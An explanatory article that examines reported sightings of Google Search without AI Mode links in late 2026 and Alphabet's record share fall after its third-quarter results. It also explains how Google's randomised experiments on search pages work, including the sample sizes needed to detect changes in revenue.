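# Google's reported tests of Search without AI Mode, October and November 2026

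## AI Mode, AI Overviews and Alphabet's share fall

AI Mode is a conversational interface inside Google Search. It gives users a long written answer in place of the usual page of links and lets them ask follow-up questions. Google opened it to everyone in the United States in May 2025. On October 30, 2026, a user posted a screenshot of Google Search without its AI Mode button, and two more reports of missing AI Mode links had appeared by November 13.

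Google often moves these links, and a missing one would usually have interested few people outside search marketing. But the day before the first screenshot, shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, suffered their largest one-day fall since the company went public, and Google had just told investors that it earns less from a search in AI Mode than from an ordinary one. Commentators asked whether Google was retreating from AI search or running a routine test. The answer depends partly on what users lose when the button is missing and on how much AI Mode contributed to the share fall.

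### What the two features do

Google answers searches with AI in two places. An AI Overview is an AI-written summary that appears on the ordinary results page alongside the usual links and ads. Many searches don't produce one. AI Mode is a separate page that consists mainly of a written answer, with links to support it.

An ordinary Google search for "running shoes for flat feet" returns ads from shoe shops, links to reviews and perhaps an AI Overview, which explains in a few sentences why some flat-footed runners choose a stability shoe and links to its sources. The user reads the overview or scrolls past it, then clicks on an ad or a link. In AI Mode, the same query returns a longer answer, which might compare several kinds of shoe and name particular models. The user can then type "under $120, and I mostly run on trails", and the next answer will still take the flat feet into account.

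An AI Mode user may well put all of that into the first question. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional searches, as Kanchwala reported in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*. Google sells advertising in both AI Mode and traditional search.

Google plays down the boundary between AI Mode and AI Overviews. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) described "one seamless search experience across AI Overviews and AI Mode". The search consultant Marie Haynes (2026) similarly wrote of the October call, in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, that AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional Search are becoming one product. That may be a fair description of what ordinary users experience, but the distinction still matters when interpreting a screenshot, because Google can remove a link to AI Mode and leave AI Overviews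 unchanged.

### Three ways into AI Mode

The best-known entry point to AI Mode is the button inside the search box on Google's homepage. The results page also has an AI Mode tab, in the row of filters alongside All, Images and News. An AI Overview can include an "Ask anything" box, where the user types a follow-up question and continues in AI Mode.

If Google removes the AI Mode button from the search box, people can still reach the same interface by running an ordinary search and clicking the AI Mode tab, or by typing into the "Ask anything" box. AI Overviews do not depend on the button, so someone who searches for running shoes from a homepage without it can still get an overview on the results page. To take AI out of Search, Google would have to close AI Mode and stop producing AI Overviews. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Is AI Mode doomed?*, an article on the advertising trade site PPC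 Land, that the first screenshot showed a search bar without an AI Mode button, not Search without AI.

The button still matters. Most people use what is in front of them, so someone who sees no AI Mode button will probably press Enter and land on the ordinary results page, with its ads. By removing the button, Google could shift a good deal of traffic away from AI Mode without closing it. One would therefore expect a missing button both in a quiet retreat from AI Mode and in a test of how much the button matters.

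PPC Land found in June 2026 that Google offers no built-in setting to turn off AI Overviews or AI Mode, and Rijo repeated the finding on November 4, after the first screenshot had appeared. The main workaround is the Web filter in the row above the results, which shows plain links but leaves both AI features in place. Since users cannot remove the AI Mode button through Google's settings, a change by Google is the most likely explanation when the button is missing, although a page that loaded badly or a browser extension could also be the cause.

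### October 28 to 30

Alphabet published its third-quarter results on Wednesday, October 28, after the stock market closed, and held its investor call the same day. On the call, Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said that AI Mode brings in less advertising money than ordinary search. *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press story from 6:29 p.m. New York time that evening, put the shares at $289.95, down more than 10%.

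On Thursday, October 29, Alphabet's Class A shares closed at $283.82, down 12.64%, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). On Friday, October 30, a user named Len Raleigh posted the screenshot on X.

Those prices imply a close of about $325 on Wednesday, before the results. Each share then lost roughly $41, about $35 of it by Wednesday evening. Investors learned of the earnings figures and Schindler's remark at almost the same time, so the share price alone can't show which of the two caused the fall.

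Alphabet's Class A shares had their worst day since they began trading in 2004, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026). Their previous worst day was in March 2020, when they fell 11.63%, according to Mones's *Google Parent Alphabet Loses About $500 Billion in a Day* (2026), which gathered its figures from several news organisations.

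Estimates of the dollar loss vary. The commonly quoted $482 billion is Yahoo Finance's calculation. Mones also lists about $479 billion from BigGo Finance, about $500 billion from NBC News and $499.8 billion from Fox Business, and attributes the differences to share classes and timing. Larger figures come from earlier in the day. Slashdot's *Alphabet Heads For a $500 Billion Drop In Market Value* (2026) quotes a Yahoo Finance figure of $524 billion at the day's low. Marketplace's *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today* (2026) gives the loss as "half a billion dollars", a slip for half a trillion. All the closing estimates imply that Alphabet was worth a little under $4 trillion the evening before.

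Only Nvidia has lost more market value in a single day, roughly $590 billion in January 2025. But dollar records have become easier to set as companies have grown. Yahoo Finance counted 18 times in 2026, before that Thursday, when a US-listed company lost $200 billion or more in a session, compared with 13 in all of 2025 and none before 2022. Alphabet's previous record was a loss of about $275 billion on July 23, the day after it reported second-quarter results.

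The percentage is the better measure of the fall, and it looks even worse compared with the rest of the market. Fortune reported that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, slipped only 0.3% that day and that four out of five of its members rose, so the fall reflected investors' concerns about Alphabet in particular.

### What disappointed investors

MK's *Google's Alphabet posts first revenue and profit miss in four years* reports that this was the first quarter in nearly four years in which Alphabet missed expectations for both revenue and profit. TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026) also covers these misses, along with the one clear success, Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and AI services. The main results and analysts' forecasts were as follows.

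| Third quarter of 2026 | Reported | Expected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings per share | $2.12 | about $3.01 | Huamani |
| Total revenue | $127.58 billion | $127.97 billion | Huamani |
| Google Services revenue | $96.3 billion | about $98.5 billion | Mones |
| Google Cloud revenue | $30.71 billion | $29.57 billion | TechSpot |
| Free cash flow | −$9.07 billion | −$2.7 billion | Mones |

More than half of the shortfall in earnings per share was unrelated to Google's products. Alphabet recorded a loss of $8.7 billion on its equity investments (its stakes in other companies), which reduced earnings by 55 cents a share. Without that loss, earnings would have been $2.67 a share, still 34 cents short.

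Total revenue was only about 0.3% below expectations. Google Services, the unit that covers search ads, YouTube and subscriptions, missed by more than $2 billion, but Cloud revenue more than doubled and made up part of the difference. Search was the main disappointment within Services. Revenue from Google Search and other advertising grew 12%, to $63.35 billion, after growing 17% in the second quarter and 19% in the first. Schindler gave AI Mode's lower earnings as one reason for the slowdown, along with currency movements and changes in advertiser spending.

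Alphabet's free cash flow was also negative for the second quarter in a row. Free cash flow is the money a company's operations bring in minus what it spends on property and equipment, which for Alphabet now largely means data centres and the chips inside them. Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion over the quarter, but it spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment, more than double what it spent a year earlier. The shortfall of about $9.1 billion was over three times what analysts had expected.

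The new information about Alphabet's capital spending was how fast the money was already going out, at a time when borrowing had become expensive. The yield on ten-year US government bonds, a benchmark for other borrowing costs, had risen above 5.3% earlier in October, its highest level since 2002. Alphabet's forecast of $195 billion to $205 billion in capital spending for 2026 is often listed among the causes of the share fall, but the company had given the same range before. The warning about 2027 was not entirely new either, since Huamani reported that chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi "continues to expect" spending to rise significantly.

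Alphabet has also committed to spend far more than it has spent so far. EconoTimes' *Alphabet’s Record Intraday Market-Value Loss Puts AI Mode Monetization in Focus* (2026) totals the commitments in the company's quarterly filing at about $1.08 trillion, made up of $924.4 billion in purchases, $130.5 billion in leases that have yet to start and $21.9 billion in future investments.

News outlets chose different causes from this list. Slashdot wrote that the news about AI Mode's revenue made the shares plunge. In the Fox Business story *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout*, Miller (2026) blamed fears about AI spending. The Associated Press first cited weaker growth, then raised the question of whether the investments will pay off. None of them could measure how much each cause contributed, and the causes overlap. A company that spends $51 billion on equipment in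 three months needs its main business to keep growing, so slower growth in Search makes the same spending look riskier.

Still, the AI Mode explanation is the narrowest of these. The loss on investments and the spending commitments would have been the same even if Google had hidden every link to AI Mode that evening. Investors' worries about Search also went beyond one interface. David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, told the Associated Press that in a market afraid of AI eating into Google's core business, "investors need to see Search accelerating, not decelerating".

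Chirag Shah, an information scientist at the University of Washington, told Marketplace that people stop clicking on ads as they come to rely on AI Overviews. If that is right, removing the AI Mode button would not help, because the overviews appear on the ordinary results page. Shah did not think Google could simply turn back, and said it is cannibalising its own product "because if they don't, somebody else will". Tom Davenport, who studies AI at Babson College, was less gloomy about the revenue, telling the same programme that the fall in Alphabet's shares was an overreaction and that Google has usually found ways to make money from new features.

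## What users saw and how it was reported

Len Raleigh, the chief executive of Optimize My Firm, posted the first screenshot on X at about 9:18 a.m. New York time on October 30, according to the timestamp encoded in the post's ID number. "Google took away AI Mode in incognito / Chrome," he wrote. He added that this was "just a test", because he still had AI Mode on other machines and in other sessions.

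Barry Schwartz (2026), who edits the trade news site Search Engine Roundtable, wrote up the post on November 3 in *Google Testing Removing AI Mode From Search Bar*. He could not make the button disappear on his own screen and wrote that Google was "supposedly" testing its removal. Much of the later coverage traces back to that short article. Two more sightings followed within ten days, each with different links missing.

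### The three sightings

Raleigh wrote that Google had taken away AI Mode, but his screenshot shows only that the AI Mode button was missing from the search box on Google's homepage. The reports of his post don't mention whether he ran a search and looked for the AI Mode tab or an AI Overview. They also leave out his country, his type of device and whether he was signed in to a Google account, as Rijo noted.

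The only technical detail he gave was the incognito window. Incognito is Chrome's private browsing mode. A new incognito window starts signed out of Google and without the cookies from the user's ordinary windows (cookies are small files that let a website recognise a returning browser). The Keyword's *Google rolls out AI Mode to all U.S. users* (2025), citing the trade site Search Engine Land, reported in June 2025 that AI Mode had begun to appear in incognito windows and no longer required a login, so a missing button in incognito was a departure from the usual page.

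The second report came from Search Engine Watch, another trade site. Android Headlines repeated it on November 10, and the Brazilian technology site TecStudio summarised it that evening. According to TecStudio's *Google pode testar busca sem a aba dedicada ao AI Mode* (2026), Search Engine Watch saw the change in an incognito window. The row of filters on the results page began with All, followed by images, videos, news and forums. The AI Mode tab, which normally comes before All, was missing from both the row and the More menu. The AI Mode button was also gone from the homepage. AI Overviews still appeared in the results.

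The search consultant Glenn Gabe posted the third set of screenshots on November 13 at about 2:22 p.m. New York time, according to X's timestamp. *Google Testing Dropping AI Mode Again* (Schwartz, 2026) covered the post 23 minutes later. Gabe had first noticed an AI Overview without its "Ask anything" box, then saw that the results page had no AI Mode tab. "Whoa, that's wild," he wrote. "Are they really testing removing AI Mode".

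Two other outlets tried to reproduce Raleigh's result. They were Android Authority (Steele, *Google spent months pushing AI mode*, 2026) and the Polish technology site Spider's Web (*Google zabrał niektórym podsumowania AI. Bada grunt po potężnym tąpnięciu na giełdzie*, 2026).

| | Len Raleigh | Search Engine Watch | Glenn Gabe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Posted October 30 | Reported by November 10 | Posted and reported November 13 |
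| Browser state | Incognito window in Chrome | Incognito window | Not given |
| Missing | AI Mode button on the homepage | AI Mode button, AI Mode tab and entry in the More menu | AI Mode tab and "Ask anything" box |
| Still there | AI Mode in other sessions and on other machines | AI Overviews and the other filters | AI Overview |
| Tried and failed to reproduce it | Schwartz, Steele, Spider's Web | No attempt reported | Schwartz |

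Raleigh photographed the homepage, Gabe photographed the results page, and Search Engine Watch looked at both. They may all have seen parts of a single version of Search from which Google had removed every entry point to AI Mode. Or they may have seen two or three separate tests, one that hides the button and another that hides the links on the results page. Nobody reported checking the button, the tab and the "Ask anything" box in the same session, so it's impossible to tell from these sightings whether there was one test or several.

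A user who loses all three entry points has to know AI Mode's web address to reach it, and few people will. If the test had only one version, Google was testing something much closer to Search without AI Mode than Raleigh's screenshot shows.

The links on the results page are also weaker evidence than the button, because Google doesn't always show them. SE Ranking's *Understanding Google's AI Mode*, a guide from a company that sells search analytics, cites the consultant Brodie Clark, who found in a sample of 3,049 queries that the AI Mode tab doesn't appear for every search. The "Ask anything" box used to be even harder to find. *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode* (Kerns, 2026) reported on August 31 that until that summer the box appeared only after the user clicked "Show more" at the bottom of an AI Overview. By then Google had begun to show overviews fully expanded,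 with the box in view, for some queries, apparently only on desktop computers.

Gabe could therefore have run a search for which Google shows no tab and a shortened overview. That seems unlikely to have misled him, since he looks at results pages for a living and both links were missing at once, but a second search in the same session would have been a useful check. Search Engine Watch's account is stronger on this point because it covers the More menu and the homepage, which looks the same whatever the user is about to type. Raleigh's single screenshot is limited evidence, but it avoids this problem for the same reason.

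### Whether the second sighting was independent

Search Engine Watch seems to have seen the change itself rather than described Raleigh's screenshot, which had been circulating for eleven days by November 10. TecStudio wrote that Search Engine Watch had observed the change. The account also includes the order of the filters, the contents of the More menu and the AI Overviews in the results. A picture of the homepage would not show these details, so they must have come from someone who looked at a results page. The two reports share only the incognito window and the missing homepage button, which Search Engine Watch might have taken from Raleigh.

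There were at least two separate observations by November 10, and Gabe's screenshots are a third. Together they are enough to dismiss the idea that Raleigh's page had loaded badly or that a browser extension had hidden the button. Chrome also turns off most extensions in incognito windows unless the user has allowed them there.

The reports are also less independent because, after November 3, people in the search trade knew that AI Mode links might be missing, and some of them went looking. Gabe's "really" suggests that he had heard about it too. Anyone who had seen a results page without an AI Mode tab in September would probably have thought nothing of it. Three reports in two weeks may therefore only reflect when people started to check. They don't show that Google began hiding the links after the share fall, or that it was hiding them from more people by mid-November than on October 30.

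### The failed attempts

Schwartz tried and failed to reproduce Raleigh's result and, ten days later, Gabe's. Steele reported that Android Authority had no success either. A reporter for Spider's Web checked several devices, platforms and browsers, found Google's AI features on all of them, and guessed that the experiment was running mainly among users in the United States.

These failures rule out a general removal, because the three outlets would almost certainly have noticed if Google had taken the button away from everyone, or from half of all users. The failures are much weaker evidence against a small test. If Google hid the button in one out of every hundred sessions, a reporter who opened twenty fresh sessions would have about an 82% chance of seeing nothing unusual. If Google hid it in half of all sessions, that chance would be about one in a million.

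None of the three said how many times they had tried, or that they had used an incognito window, the one condition Raleigh had described. If Google had withdrawn AI Mode from incognito altogether, a reporter who tried only ordinary windows would have missed it. But anyone could easily have confirmed a change of that size, and by then many people in the trade press had a reason to try.

Raleigh saw AI Mode disappear in one session and remain in others. One would expect this if Google were randomly assigning sessions to different versions of the page, which the failures also suggest.

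### Whether AI Overviews disappeared

Spider's Web made the most dramatic claim, with a headline saying, in translation, that Google had taken AI summaries away from some users and was testing the ground after a huge fall on the stock market. The line beneath described a version of Google without artificial intelligence, in which any query brings up only raw results. If that were right, Google would have been testing a much bigger change than removing a button.

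The article bases this on Raleigh's post and replies to it. Spider's Web paraphrased the post as a report that Google had switched off the AI functions in his search engine, but Raleigh had mentioned only AI Mode, and a screenshot of the homepage can't show whether overviews would appear on the results page. In the replies, according to Spider's Web, several X users said they had checked for themselves and noticed that AI elements sometimes vanish from Google Search. The article didn't name those users or specify which elements they meant.

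Even if the replies are accurate, they may not describe a test of Search without overviews. Many searches never produce an AI Overview, so a person who runs a few queries to see whether the AI has gone will soon find a page without one. SEOFOMO's *This Week in SEO & AI Search* (2026), a newsletter dated November 8, lists an article by Schwartz reporting that Google had moved AI Overviews for brands to the right-hand column. Someone who searched for a company that week and looked for the summary in its usual place could also easily have concluded that it had disappeared.

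Both of the later sightings, however, included AI Overviews. Search Engine Watch still saw them in its results, and Gabe must have had one on his screen, because he complained that a box was missing from inside it. Rijo wrote on November 4 that nobody had described AI Overviews as affected and that only the button had been reported missing. That was a fair account of Raleigh's post, but Rijo published it about eleven hours before the Spider's Web article and was not responding to the replies that article cites.

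The claim that Google took away AI Overviews is probably wrong, because no screenshot supports it and the two sightings that cover a results page contradict it. Google runs many tests, so it may have been running a different one, without overviews, on the people who replied to Raleigh. But their replies, as Spider's Web reported them, are too vague to show this.

The most likely source of the mistake is that the two features are similar. Spider's Web explained both correctly at the top of its article, but it described what had vanished as "AI functions" and "AI elements", which could mean either feature. Readers could then mistake a missing link to one feature for the loss of both.

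### What changed in the retelling

Schwartz used the word "supposedly" in his first article and said he could not replicate the change. His headline included neither caveat and stated that Google "tests" removing the button, so it was more confident than the article.

Coverage soon dropped the warnings. Rijo found that Search Engine Roundtable's own daily recap left them out the same day. On November 4 NewsBytes repeated the story as fact and said, without naming a source, that the test was meant to study how much people use or miss the shortcut. In Brazil, less than an hour after Schwartz's article went up, Fraga (2026) published *Google testa remover botão do AI Mode da busca*, a headline that also stated the test as fact, and invited readers to understand "the experiment". By November 13 Schwartz had dropped the caution himself. He introduced Gabe's screenshots as a sequel to "our reports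 of Google removing the AI Mode buttons from the Google homepage", although the original report was about one user's button.

That second article was also confusing about which link had gone. Its headline was about Google dropping AI Mode from the "Search Bar", the phrase Schwartz had used ten days earlier for the box on the homepage. Gabe had lost the tab in the row of filters. A reader comparing the two headlines would think a second person had seen Raleigh's missing button, but Gabe's screenshots were of a different page.

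Some coverage embellished the report, but TecStudio wrote throughout that Google "may" be testing the change and reminded readers that the report described one specific situation. The claims about money were worse than the dropped "supposedly", which did limited harm because later sightings made it more likely that Google had hidden some links.

Steele wrote that Alphabet lost $500 million in market value, and the article's summary and search description give the same figure. The loss was nearly $500 billion. Alphabet's shares fell $41 on October 29, whereas a $500 million loss would have lowered them by about four cents. The error looks accidental, since Steele cited NBC News, which had estimated the loss at about $500 billion. Rijo pointed out the error the next day.

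Two accounts made a subtler error about Schindler's remarks to investors. Steele gave the figure for the fall in Alphabet's value, then wrote that on the investor call Schindler "attributed the loss" to weak advertising revenue from AI Mode. Spider's Web likewise wrote that Schindler blamed the company's losses on AI Mode's low revenue, and gave the fall in its market value in the next sentence. But Schindler spoke on Wednesday, October 28, the day before the record fall, and was explaining why growth in search revenue had slowed. Alphabet made an overall profit that quarter, earning $2.12 a share.

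This mistake matters more than the missing zeros because anyone who believed it would naturally see the missing AI Mode button as Google's response to its losses. Steele and Spider's Web reported that Google itself had blamed AI Mode for the loss of half a trillion dollars, and that the button went missing a few days later. In the corrected version, an executive gave AI Mode as one of several reasons for slower growth, and investors then sold the shares for a variety of reasons. Spider's Web explicitly linked the missing button to the loss, writing that the company was looking for a way to get the situation under control.

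### The explanations on offer

| Explanation | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| A routine test on a small share of users | Raleigh, Schwartz |
| A test of how much people use or miss the button | NewsBytes |
| A test of what AI Mode does to revenue | Spider's Web, and unnamed people cited by Schwartz |
| Withholding AI Mode from users whom Google cannot track | Steele, as a possibility |
| A step back from AI in Search | Spider's Web, and Steele as a possibility |
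| No evidence of a retreat | Rijo |

None of these explanations came from Google. Schwartz's draws on long experience covering the company. Search Engine Roundtable credits him with more than 39,000 articles, many of them about small changes to Google's pages. On November 3 he guessed that Google wanted to compare how the search bar performs with and without the button. Ten days later he mentioned that "some suspect" a test of revenue, but thought this might be another test in which Google hides features from some users, "as it has done forever".

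The first three explanations in the table are compatible. "Routine" describes how Google runs such a test, and the other two describe what it might measure. A company that hides a button from a small group of users will probably want to know both whether they miss it and whether they click on more ads without it. Spider's Web's reasoning about revenue is sensible but limited. AI Mode reduces the need to scroll through a results page, where Google shows many of its ads, so Google has an interest in learning how its income changes when fewer people use AI Mode. But it had that interest before the share fall, and we can't infer from it what Google would do with the results.

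Steele's separate suggestion is that Google might be testing whether AI Mode is worth offering to people it can't track across the web and target with ads. The only two sightings with a reported browser state were in incognito windows, which seems to support this. But search marketers often use incognito windows to see results that their browsing history hasn't shaped, so they would tend to find any test there, even one unrelated to privacy. Chrome also discards the cookies once the user has closed every incognito window, so the next incognito session looks to Google like a new visitor. A person who starts many such sessions has many chances of landing in a small test.

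Another objection is commercial. Search advertising depends heavily on the words the user types, so a shoe shop would still pay to reach someone who searches for running shoes in an incognito window, even if Google knows nothing else about them. Also, if Google had made it a rule to withhold AI Mode from incognito users, Raleigh's result should have been easy to reproduce. This last objection wouldn't apply if Google were only running a small test of the rule, but that explanation would need some evidence beyond the two incognito sightings.

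Google may have been changing incognito searches for other reasons. SEOFOMO's *The Latest in SEO & AI Search* (2026), from November 22, links to a blog post titled "Google Killing Incognito Searches?" on the site of Nozzle, a company that tracks search rankings. The newsletter introduced the post by remarking that rank tracking is getting harder. If Google was restricting what incognito windows show to hinder automated tracking, some AI Mode links might have disappeared as a side effect. This is speculation, but at least as plausible as the idea that Google has no use for users it can't identify.

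The idea that Google was stepping back from AI has the least evidence behind it. Spider's Web inferred it from the timing and from the mistaken account of what Schindler had said. Steele called it a "heady possibility" that Google might return to basic search, which reads more like a wish than a forecast. Rijo looked at the same screenshot on November 4 and concluded that nothing so far showed Google giving up on AI Mode, partly because the company had extended AI Mode advertising to ten more countries that week. There had been only one sighting at that point. The two that followed show that more links were missing, but not why.

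### Google's silence

Rijo wrote on November 4 that Google had not commented in any of the reports. According to TecStudio, Android Headlines reported the same on November 10. Schwartz's November 13 article also contains no statement from Google, but he published it so soon after Gabe's post that he had little time to get one. No later comment from Google on the missing links is known.

Google did discuss other changes to AI Mode and its homepage. Three days after Gabe's post, *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that Rajan Patel of Google had confirmed two small changes another user had spotted: AI Mode no longer displayed the name of its underlying model at the top of the page, and subscribers to a cheaper plan could now use a model previously reserved for a more expensive one. On November 20, *Google’s homepage is losing its iconic ‘Google Search’ button*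 (Mehta, 2026) reported that Robby Stein, a vice president of product for Google Search, had used X to announce a new homepage.

Stein had confirmed an earlier homepage test. In August, after users noticed that three shortcuts to AI features had replaced the "Google Search" button, he wrote on X that Google was trying the layout on a small number of people, according to Android Authority's *Google is testing Search without the 'Google Search' button* (2026).

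Little can be concluded from the contrast. The reports don't make clear whether anyone asked Google directly, and "has not commented" could mean either that Google declined to answer or that nobody asked. The August test also gave AI features more room, which Google was happy to talk about. A test that hid AI Mode was a more awkward subject in the weeks after the share fall, when any confirmation would have become a story about Google's doubts. Google therefore had reason to keep quiet whether the test was routine or a retreat.

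## What a controlled experiment could show

Google hasn't explained the missing links, but it has published a good deal about how it tests changes to Search. It usually runs controlled experiments, in which it randomly assigns users to different versions of a page and compares what they do. Random assignment makes the groups similar apart from the page they see, so if their behaviour differs by more than chance would produce, the page is probably the cause.

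### How Google tests a page

Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* describes how the company tests changes to Search. Engineers turn a feature on for a small share of people, usually 0.1% at first, and compare them with a control group that doesn't have it. The engineers look at what people click on, how many searches people make, how often they abandon a search and how long they take to click on a result. Senior engineers and data scientists then review the figures and decide whether to launch the change for everyone.

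Google's latest published counts are for 2023, when it ran 16,871 experiments on live traffic and made 4,781 launches. *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better* (Sullivan, 2020) gives more than 17,000 experiments and about 3,600 launches for 2019. Several experiments can serve one launch, so the ratio of launches to experiments isn't a success rate. Still, someone who sees an unfamiliar version of Google's page has little reason to expect it to stay.

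Google can run this many tests because one user can be in several at once. *Overlapping Experiment Infrastructure* (Tang, Agarwal, O'Brien and Meyer, 2010) describes the system. The settings that control a page are sorted into layers, so that the colour of the links might belong to one layer and the ranking of results to another. A user can be in only one experiment per layer, but each layer makes its own random assignment. The people in a test of link colours are therefore spread evenly across the tests in every other layer, so those tests don't distort the comparison. To assign a user, the system combines the user's cookie with the layer's number and uses the result to place the user in one of 1,000 groups. An experiment that takes ten of those groups gets 1% of users.

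Search Engine Land's *Inside Google's secret search systems* reports that a list of about 1,200 Search experiments was grouped into "overlapping domains" for shopping, travel, sports and other subjects, so Google probably still uses some version of the 2010 design.

Overlap between tests can also help show whether the three sightings came from one experiment or several. If one test hid the AI Mode button from 1% of sessions and an independent test hid the AI Mode tab from another 1%, only one session in 10,000 would be missing both. Search Engine Watch saw neither, and Gabe saw neither the tab nor the "Ask anything" box. Each probably saw a single version of Search that hid several links.

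### Why an incognito window can differ

Google recognises signed-in users by their account and signed-out users by a browser cookie, as Liu (2025) explained when describing one of the company's tests in *EU 2025 Report on the value of news content*. Users stay in the same group throughout the test, but anyone who signs in, signs out or resets the cookie counts as a different user.

Raleigh's incognito window would have started without his account or his usual cookies, so Google would have given it a new cookie and a new group assignment. His ordinary windows would have stayed in their old groups. One person can therefore have AI Mode in one window but not in another, at the same time and on the same computer.

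The same mechanism explains why reporters could fail to reproduce a real test. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a test covers 1% of sessions, so a reporter who opens 20 fresh sessions has an 82% chance (0.99^20) of missing it. The reporter would need 69 fresh sessions for an even chance of seeing the change and 299 for a 95% chance. The 1% figure is realistic, since Search Engine Roundtable once quoted Google's John Mueller on the company's "1% launches". Google usually starts at 0.1%, and at that rate a reporter who opens 20 sessions would miss the test 98% of the time.

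Those figures assume that every session is a new draw. Reloading the page doesn't produce a new draw because the cookie stays the same, so a reporter who checks ten times on a phone and ten times on a laptop may have made only two draws. Google can also limit a test to certain countries, so a reporter elsewhere, such as the one at the Polish site Spider's Web, might never see it.

A crowd is much more likely to find a small test than any one reporter is. If 1,000 people each open one fresh session, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them will see a test that covers 0.1% of sessions. One would expect a small test to produce a few sightings and many failed attempts to find it.

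### Removing a feature to find out what it adds

Google might hide AI Mode from some users to measure its value, even if it plans to keep the feature. Once everyone has AI Mode, Google can't measure that value by comparing people who use it with people who don't, because keen users may be people who search a lot anyway. It needs to hide the feature from a randomly chosen group, so that the difference between that group and everyone else shows what the feature adds.

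Companies also make the same comparison before launching a feature. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analysed an experiment in which The Washington Post assigned 37,561 readers, by browser cookie, to site search with or without AI answers. About seven in ten got the version without AI answers. Their assignment was not a sign that the newspaper was having second thoughts about AI, because it was preparing to launch the feature.

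In its clearest public example of a removal test, Google removed results from more than 13,000 news publishers' websites for 1% of users in eight EU countries from November 14, 2024 to January 31, 2025. In the last four weeks, that group had 0.77% fewer daily web search users than the control group. Search advertising revenue was practically unchanged, at 0.02% higher with a margin of error of about half a percentage point.

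Google ran the experiment to measure how much money news earned it. Publishers were asking Google to pay for their content, and the result helped Google argue that the content earned it nothing. Industry experts called the research self-serving and questioned its design (Maher, 2025, *Google news revenue research ‘self serving’, ‘pure propaganda’ say industry experts*). Google later added to its announcement, *Our experiment on the value of European news content* (2025), that the assessor Coalfire had confirmed the set-up and the calculations. Even if the critics are right, the experiment shows that Google will remove a large part of its results for eleven weeks just to measure what that part is worth.

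None of this is evidence against Google dropping AI Mode, because a company considering that would also hide the feature from a small group first.

### What Google could measure

Google would compare the users who lost the links with a control group that kept them. Four measures matter most.

| Measure | Likely effect of hiding AI Mode | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Searches per user | Could rise or fall | One long AI Mode question may replace several ordinary searches, so more searches can mean worse service |
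| Return visits | Fall, if people miss AI Mode | Habits change slowly |
| Ad clicks | Rise, if people go back to the ordinary results page | Some clicks are worth far more than others |
| Revenue per user | Could rise or fall | A few expensive clicks can swing the average |

Google's public description of its tests doesn't list revenue among the measures, but Liu's report shows that the company can track it in an experiment. Revenue per user would be a more useful measure than revenue per search. Revenue per search would almost certainly rise if Google hid AI Mode, because ordinary searches earn more, but Google would still lose money if people then searched much less.

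The result also depends on which links to AI Mode Google hides. Google would have to hide every entry point to measure the value of AI Mode, because a test that hides only the button measures only the value of that button.

Researchers outside Google have tested removing AI Overviews from Search. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) had 1,065 people in the United States install a Chrome extension for two weeks. The extension removed AI Overviews for a randomly chosen group. On searches that would have produced an overview, clicks on ordinary links rose from 0.38 to 0.61 per search. Agarwal and Sen found no effect on ad clicks or on the number of searches.

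For a third group, the extension sent every search to AI Mode. Many participants in this group left the study, and others installed more extensions to avoid AI Mode. Agarwal and Sen treat this group's results as exploratory because the people who put up with AI Mode for two weeks were probably unusual. The reactions suggest that people dislike having AI Mode forced on them, but they don't show whether people would miss an optional AI Mode button.

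The finding on ad clicks is encouraging for Google, but each of the study's two main groups had fewer than 400 people. A study this small would probably not have detected a change of a few percent in ad clicks, which would be worth billions of dollars to Google.

### How many users a revenue test needs

A common rule of thumb gives the number of users needed in each group:

n = 16σ²/δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much users differ from one another, and δ is the smallest change the company wants to detect. The 16 is rounded, and it gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no change.

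Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the average user brings in $1 of advertising revenue a week, with a standard deviation of $10. The spread is wide because most people click on no ads in a given week, while a few click on very expensive ones. To detect a 1% change, which is one cent, Google would need 16 × 10² / 0.01², or 16 million, users in each group under the rule.

To detect a 1% change in weekly revenue with 1% of users in each group, the search engine would need 1.6 billion users a week. With 0.1% in each group, it would need 16 billion, about twice the world's population. A test of the size Google usually starts with could therefore reveal a broken page or a large change in clicks, but not a 1% change in weekly revenue. Detecting a 10% change would take only 160,000 users per group.

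The invented spread is probably too wide. The eight countries in Google's news test have fewer than 200 million inhabitants between them, so 1% of users can't have been much more than two million people, and Google still measured revenue to within about half a percent. It averaged over four weeks, which smooths out some of the variation caused by expensive clicks. But many people never press the AI Mode button, so removing it won't change their behaviour. Including them in a test reduces the average effect, and detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many users.

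### Why a few weeks may not be enough

Hiding AI Mode might raise revenue at first, as people see pages with more ads, and lower it later, as some of them switch to a rival chatbot. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Google researchers Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied a similar problem, in which people learn to ignore ads after seeing too many poor ones. A short test can show higher revenue from more ads because it ends before users have learned to ignore them.

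They solved this by keeping the same users in the test for months and then showing both groups the same page again. Any remaining difference must come from habits formed during the test. Google could hide the links to AI Mode from one group for three months, restore them, and check whether those users then searched less than the control group.

However, this method gives a result only at the end. To track the change as it happens, the researchers added a group drawn anew each day. Its members see the new page that day but have almost always seen the old one before, so comparing them with the long-term group isolates what the long-term group has learned.

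These studies led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which the researchers reported was good for both users and revenue. They also built models to predict long-term effects from short tests, but left out changes to the interface, which they found much harder to model. Google would probably need a long test to learn the lasting effect of removing an AI Mode button.

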